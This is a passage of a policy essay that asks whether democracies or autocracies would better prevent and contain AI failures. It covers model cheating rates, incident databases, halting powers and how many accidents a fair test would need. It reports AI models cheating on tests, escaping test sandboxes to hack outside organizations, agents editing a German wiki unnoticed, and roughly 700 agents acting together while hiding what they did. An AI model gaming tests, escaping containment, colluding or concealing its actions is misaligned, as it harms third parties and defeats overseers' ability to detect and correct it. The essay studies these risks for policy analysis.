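| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Regime type cannot explain the gap, because all four companies operate under the same federal government and Google made two of the models, including the worst. Differences in training or ability are more likely causes. Similarly, the Onagawa nuclear plant survived the tsunami that destroyed Fukushima Daiichi because its builders had made better choices under the same regulator.

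The results suggest that a country should not be judged only by its average developer. If one reckless company is enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety of a country's worst developer may matter more than that of its typical one. However, cheating in a test is much less serious than causing a catastrophe, and a more capable model could do great harm even if it rarely cheats.

### Counting AI incidents by country

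Public databases of AI incidents may offer a more direct comparison. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both depend heavily on news reports, so they have the same reporting bias as disaster databases and omit failures that journalists never hear about, including most of those inside companies.

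The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The hazard category is broad. An entry from May 2026, OECD's *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026), classifies news coverage of a policy warning as a hazard, although no AI system had malfunctioned. Countries where companies and journalists discuss AI risk openly will have more entries like this one, whether or not their systems are more dangerous.

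Incidents are also hard to assign to a single country. Remler reports that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have used models from China's Zhipu. If such a tool deleted a German hospital's records, a researcher could assign the failure to China, where the model was built, to the United States, whose company sold the tool, or to Germany, where patients suffered. Raw counts also don't account for how much people use AI. A country with 300 incidents and 300 million users has a lower rate than one with 100 incidents and 50 million users.

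The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and whether a known failure keeps happening. Comparing countries would require companies to report incidents under the same definitions and to disclose how widely people use their systems. California is due to begin publishing annual summaries of its incident reports in 2027, but without naming the companies.

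## Whether the record carries over to AI failures

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can compare how democracies and autocracies cope with one. But researchers can ask why regime type seemed to matter more in some past disasters than in others, and whether AI failures resemble the ones where it did.

### Five conditions for protection

Elections and a free press seem to protect people best against famine, which meets five conditions that other disasters meet only in part. A failed harvest and rising food prices give a visible warning. Months usually pass before people die in large numbers, so the government has time to act. Most of the people at risk can vote. They expect the government to organize relief, so they can blame it if relief fails. Droughts also recur, so officials and voters can learn from earlier ones.

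Protection weakens when even one condition is missing. Bengalis could not vote out the British government in 1943. People in Bhopal could vote, but few of them knew what the factory's tanks contained. The table compares five kinds of disaster on these conditions.

| Disaster | Visible warning | Time to act | Victims who can vote | Blame | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Failed harvests, rising prices | Months | Most, except under foreign rule or siege | Usually clear | Frequent droughts |
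| Earthquakes | Known fault zones, but no date | Decades to build well, then seconds | Most | Clear when badly built houses collapse | Frequent in some countries |
| Reactor accidents | Known to engineers, rarely to the public | Years to fix a flaw, then hours or days | Most, but fallout crosses borders | Clear after an open inquiry | Three meltdowns, many near misses |
| COVID-19 | First cases, if officials report them | Days to weeks | Only those at home | Disputed | Earlier epidemics, later waves |
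| AI failures | Test results, mostly inside companies | Seconds to years | Often few, because people use the same models worldwide | Split among developers, users and regulators | Many small incidents, no catastrophe |

The entries for AI failures are the least certain, because the term covers everything from a faulty benefits program to a system that nobody can shut down. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how the more dangerous failures might begin.

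In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). None of the organizations had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

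KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes another break-in in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August because its first review had left out some test sessions. OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026). Nobody detected the edits until late August, and OpenAI disclosed them only after Reuters had reported them.

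None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they met few of the five conditions. The victims had no visible warning, and those in Germany could not vote in American elections. Anthropic and its testing firm shared the blame for the loss of isolation. Developers could learn from the incidents, but only after discovering them.

### Four kinds of AI failure

Regime type can affect disasters through four channels: leaders' wish to stay in power, the flow of information, checks on bad decisions, and state capacity. How many of these could help prevent or limit an AI failure depends on how fast it unfolds, where its victims live, and whether anyone notices it.

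Slow, visible harm most resembles famine, and all four channels could work against it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because it relied on a risk-scoring algorithm. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. But the accusations had gone on for years by then, and the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. Even when harm is visible, voters may have other priorities, especially if the victims are a small minority.

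A sudden accident at one site, such as an AI system opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant, would be more like Bhopal or Three Mile Island. An election cannot help with an accident that is over in an hour, and few voters will have heard of the danger beforehand. Checks could work earlier if the law requires a license to use AI in dangerous plants and courts enforce that requirement. State capacity also matters, because inspectors have to understand the software. Companies could prevent a second accident by sharing information about near misses, as American nuclear operators began to do after 1979. Blame would be easier to assign than in most AI failures, since investigators would have only one site and one operator to examine.

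Voters have less reason to punish their government for an AI failure when much of the harm falls on people in other countries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections, so a single flaw could cause failures at many businesses at once. If a faulty model harmed 10,000 hospital patients and 9,000 of them lived abroad, voters in the developer's country would have suffered only a tenth of the damage.

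Information may be the most useful channel here, because a prompt warning lets other countries stop using the model. Foreign regulators and courts can also restrict it, if they have the expertise to judge it. Their access to the model depends partly on the developer's government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Holding the models back may be a reasonable precaution against theft, but it also excludes experts who could notice a problem that American testers missed.

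Loss of control that goes unnoticed is the hardest case for democracy, because voters cannot punish a failure they have not heard of and a court usually needs someone to bring a complaint. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on the best warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on the developers, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

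An AI system, unlike a drought or a cracked dam, might also hide its own failure. After the Hugging Face hack, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and often tried to hide what they had done. Information and state capacity could still help, but only if someone inside the company or with access to its records is looking for problems and can report them safely.

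### The case for carrying the pattern over

The best argument that democracies will handle AI better is that critics, employees, legislatures and courts can all act before an accident, without waiting for an election. In their study of earlier epidemics, McMann and Tisch found the clearest reductions in deaths where legislatures and courts could restrain the executive.

Employees and the press have already put pressure on AI companies in the United States. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in company shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter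 asking for the right to warn the public.

Legislators have acted too. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a new AI regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally, which would address the danger of a model escaping during testing.

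The incidents of 2026 also show that openness can help one company learn from another's failure. Anthropic looked for break-ins because a rival had disclosed one. It later agreed to give METR broad access to its records and to let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

However, these protections have large gaps. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the dangers described in the open letter were mostly legal. California's law was supposed to help, but late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects, as Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Kokotajlo's case is also a poor guide to how the typical employee behaves, since few people will give up that much money to criticize their employer.

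Democratic governments can also withhold technical information when they link a technology to national security, as the British government did with the Windscale report. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outside experts cannot point out weaknesses in the tests without seeing them.

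It is also unclear how well the laws would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) because so little is known about which measures reduce catastrophic risk. A democracy may therefore pass laws before an accident and still choose ineffective ones. Its main advantage would be that critics can say the laws are ineffective and legislators can amend them.

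### The case against

Private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and voters cannot remove their managers. Elections can affect these companies only through the government, which may know less about the technology than the companies do.

A company also has less reason than society to avoid a huge accident. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and the early release looks profitable. Lawsuits cannot fully correct this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the rest of the damage.

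Voters could demand stricter rules, but they tend to neglect protection against rare disasters, as they do with flood defenses. AI may be a partial exception, since it is in the news every day. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues describe, voters wanted the next American president to support slowing AI down. But people give up nothing by supporting a slowdown in a poll, whereas a real slowdown might mean lower share prices or fewer new medicines. Politicians also can't tell from the poll how many people would change their vote over the issue.

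AI failures could also happen much faster than elections or legislation, with serious damage done within a day. China's famine lasted three years, long enough for voters in a democracy to remove the government responsible. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed the bill, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once.

A more basic problem is that AI could make rulers less dependent on public support. Selectorate theory assumes that leaders depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can withdraw their cooperation. If a government could automate much of its army and administration, its leader might need far fewer people and have less reason to protect the rest. This is speculative, but it could weaken even a reliable pattern from the past century as AI improves.

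These objections most weaken the claim that fear of losing an election will make leaders prevent AI catastrophes. They are weaker against the case for open criticism and independent checks, which can work without waiting for voters. But those checks need access to the companies' models and records, which American law does not yet guarantee.

### Speed of command and the power to halt

An autocracy might have an advantage if safety depends on stopping a company quickly. In November 2020, China's government halted the financial company Ant Group's stock-market listing, which would have been the world's largest, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators shortly beforehand, so the case also shows how a government can use this power to discipline a critic.

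The American government acted almost as abruptly in June 2026. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on a Tuesday, and officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). That Friday afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models. The company took them offline for everyone the same day (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

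The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Officials were approving access one customer at a time, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

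A democracy can therefore halt the release of a model within days. But the order to Anthropic covered access to two finished models, and making every leading company stop training new ones would be harder. The government also did not explain its security concerns in the order. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Without such a process, officials could stop a safe model by mistake or favor one company over another, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

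The power to halt an AI developer is useful only if a leader wants to use it. Both governments want their country to lead in AI, and either might hesitate to stop its best developer while a foreign rival continued. A Chinese leader would face fewer legal obstacles but might also hear about the danger later, as happened with COVID-19. If a warning takes two weeks to reach the leader, acting on it in an hour instead of a day makes little difference.

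China may have an advantage in planning. Its emergency response law covers prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a national system that assigns responsibilities and can mobilize resources quickly. In April 2025 an American think tank ran a simulation of a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). But one person's comment after an exercise is weak evidence about a whole government, and China also had a plan and reporting system before COVID-19.

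Neither kind of government could respond in time to the fastest failures. Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental ones, such as trading agents that trigger each other, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that pause stock markets and shut down reactors. Someone has to install these beforehand, so preparation and technical skill matter more than how quickly a government can give orders.

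Gruetzemacher expects an AI system that actively resists control to require harsher measures, which could include cutting off networks or even electricity. An autocrat might find it easier than a democratic leader would to order a blackout that would kill people in hospitals and on home ventilators. This could be an advantage if the alarm is correct. But suppose a blackout would kill 2,000 people and, if the threat is real, save 10,000. Ordering it then saves lives on average only if more than one alarm in five is real. A leader whose officials are afraid to contradict him may act quickly on a false alarm.

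### How many accidents a fair test would need

Waiting for enough accidents to compare the two regime types directly would take far too long. Suppose researchers observe both types for the same number of country-years to test whether accidents are twice as frequent under one as under the other. If the rates are equal, each type should have about half the accidents. If one rate is double the other, the type with the higher rate should have about two-thirds of them.

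Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real doubling. The standard values for these two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of accidents needed is approximately

((1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½))² ≈ 68.

On average, about 45 of the 68 would happen on the more dangerous side and 23 on the other. If both sides together average 1.5 accidents per 100 country-years, the total observation time is

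68 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 4,533 country-years,

or over 2,200 on each side. Deadly famines were about that frequent in Plümper and Neumayer's data, which contained only about half the number needed to detect a doubling in frequency.

For AI, the problem is much worse because only two countries lead. With one country on each side, the comparison would take more than 2,200 years. If each country averaged one serious accident a year, it would still take 34 years, and the AI systems at the end would have little in common with those at the beginning.

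The first few catastrophes would reveal very little about the underlying rates. If the United States and China had equal rates, five accidents would split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5 percent of the time. Even five out of five in the same country would not meet the usual 5 percent standard. Six out of six would, since chance alone would produce that result about 3 percent of the time. But if one country really were twice as accident-prone, the chance that all of the first six accidents would happen there is only

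(⅔)⁶ ≈ 9 percent.

Even if one country's rate were ten times the other's, it would take about nine accidents to detect the difference with 80 percent power. Finding no evidence of a difference after two or three accidents would therefore not rule out a very large one.

The test would be harder in practice. If one country had only a tenth of the total exposure, perhaps because it had fewer advanced models, detecting a doubled rate there would take about 124 accidents instead of 68. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. If a flaw in one popular model caused failures at 50 companies in a week, researchers would have to count them as closer to one event than to 50.

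More accidents would not solve the problem of having only two countries to compare. Besides regime type, the United States and China differ in how many developers they have, how advanced their models are and how companies raise money. After 68 accidents, researchers might know which country was more dangerous but not whether regime type was the reason. Accidents in other countries would help only if those countries built their own advanced systems. The failure of an American model in Brazil is weak evidence of how Brazil's government would supervise a developer.

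Small incidents are much more common. They may become a lasting feature of life with AI, as Jackson warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), which would at least give researchers more to study. Anthropic's initial review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in about 47,000. If two groups of models averaged that rate, researchers could expect 68 break-ins in

68 × 47,002 ≈ 3.2 million runs.

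Computers can run that many tests, so researchers could compare models and companies long before they could compare countries. But the rate would depend heavily on how the tests were set up, since Anthropic's models could reach outside organizations only because of a mistake about internet access. Small incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes. Deaths in Chinese coal mines, for example, had been falling for years before the Liushenyu explosion.

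Researchers could also measure how long incidents stay hidden to help test the information channel. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and the edits to the German wiki went unnoticed for roughly two months after they stopped. Comparing these delays across countries would require companies to disclose when each incident began, and the data would still omit incidents that companies never disclose.
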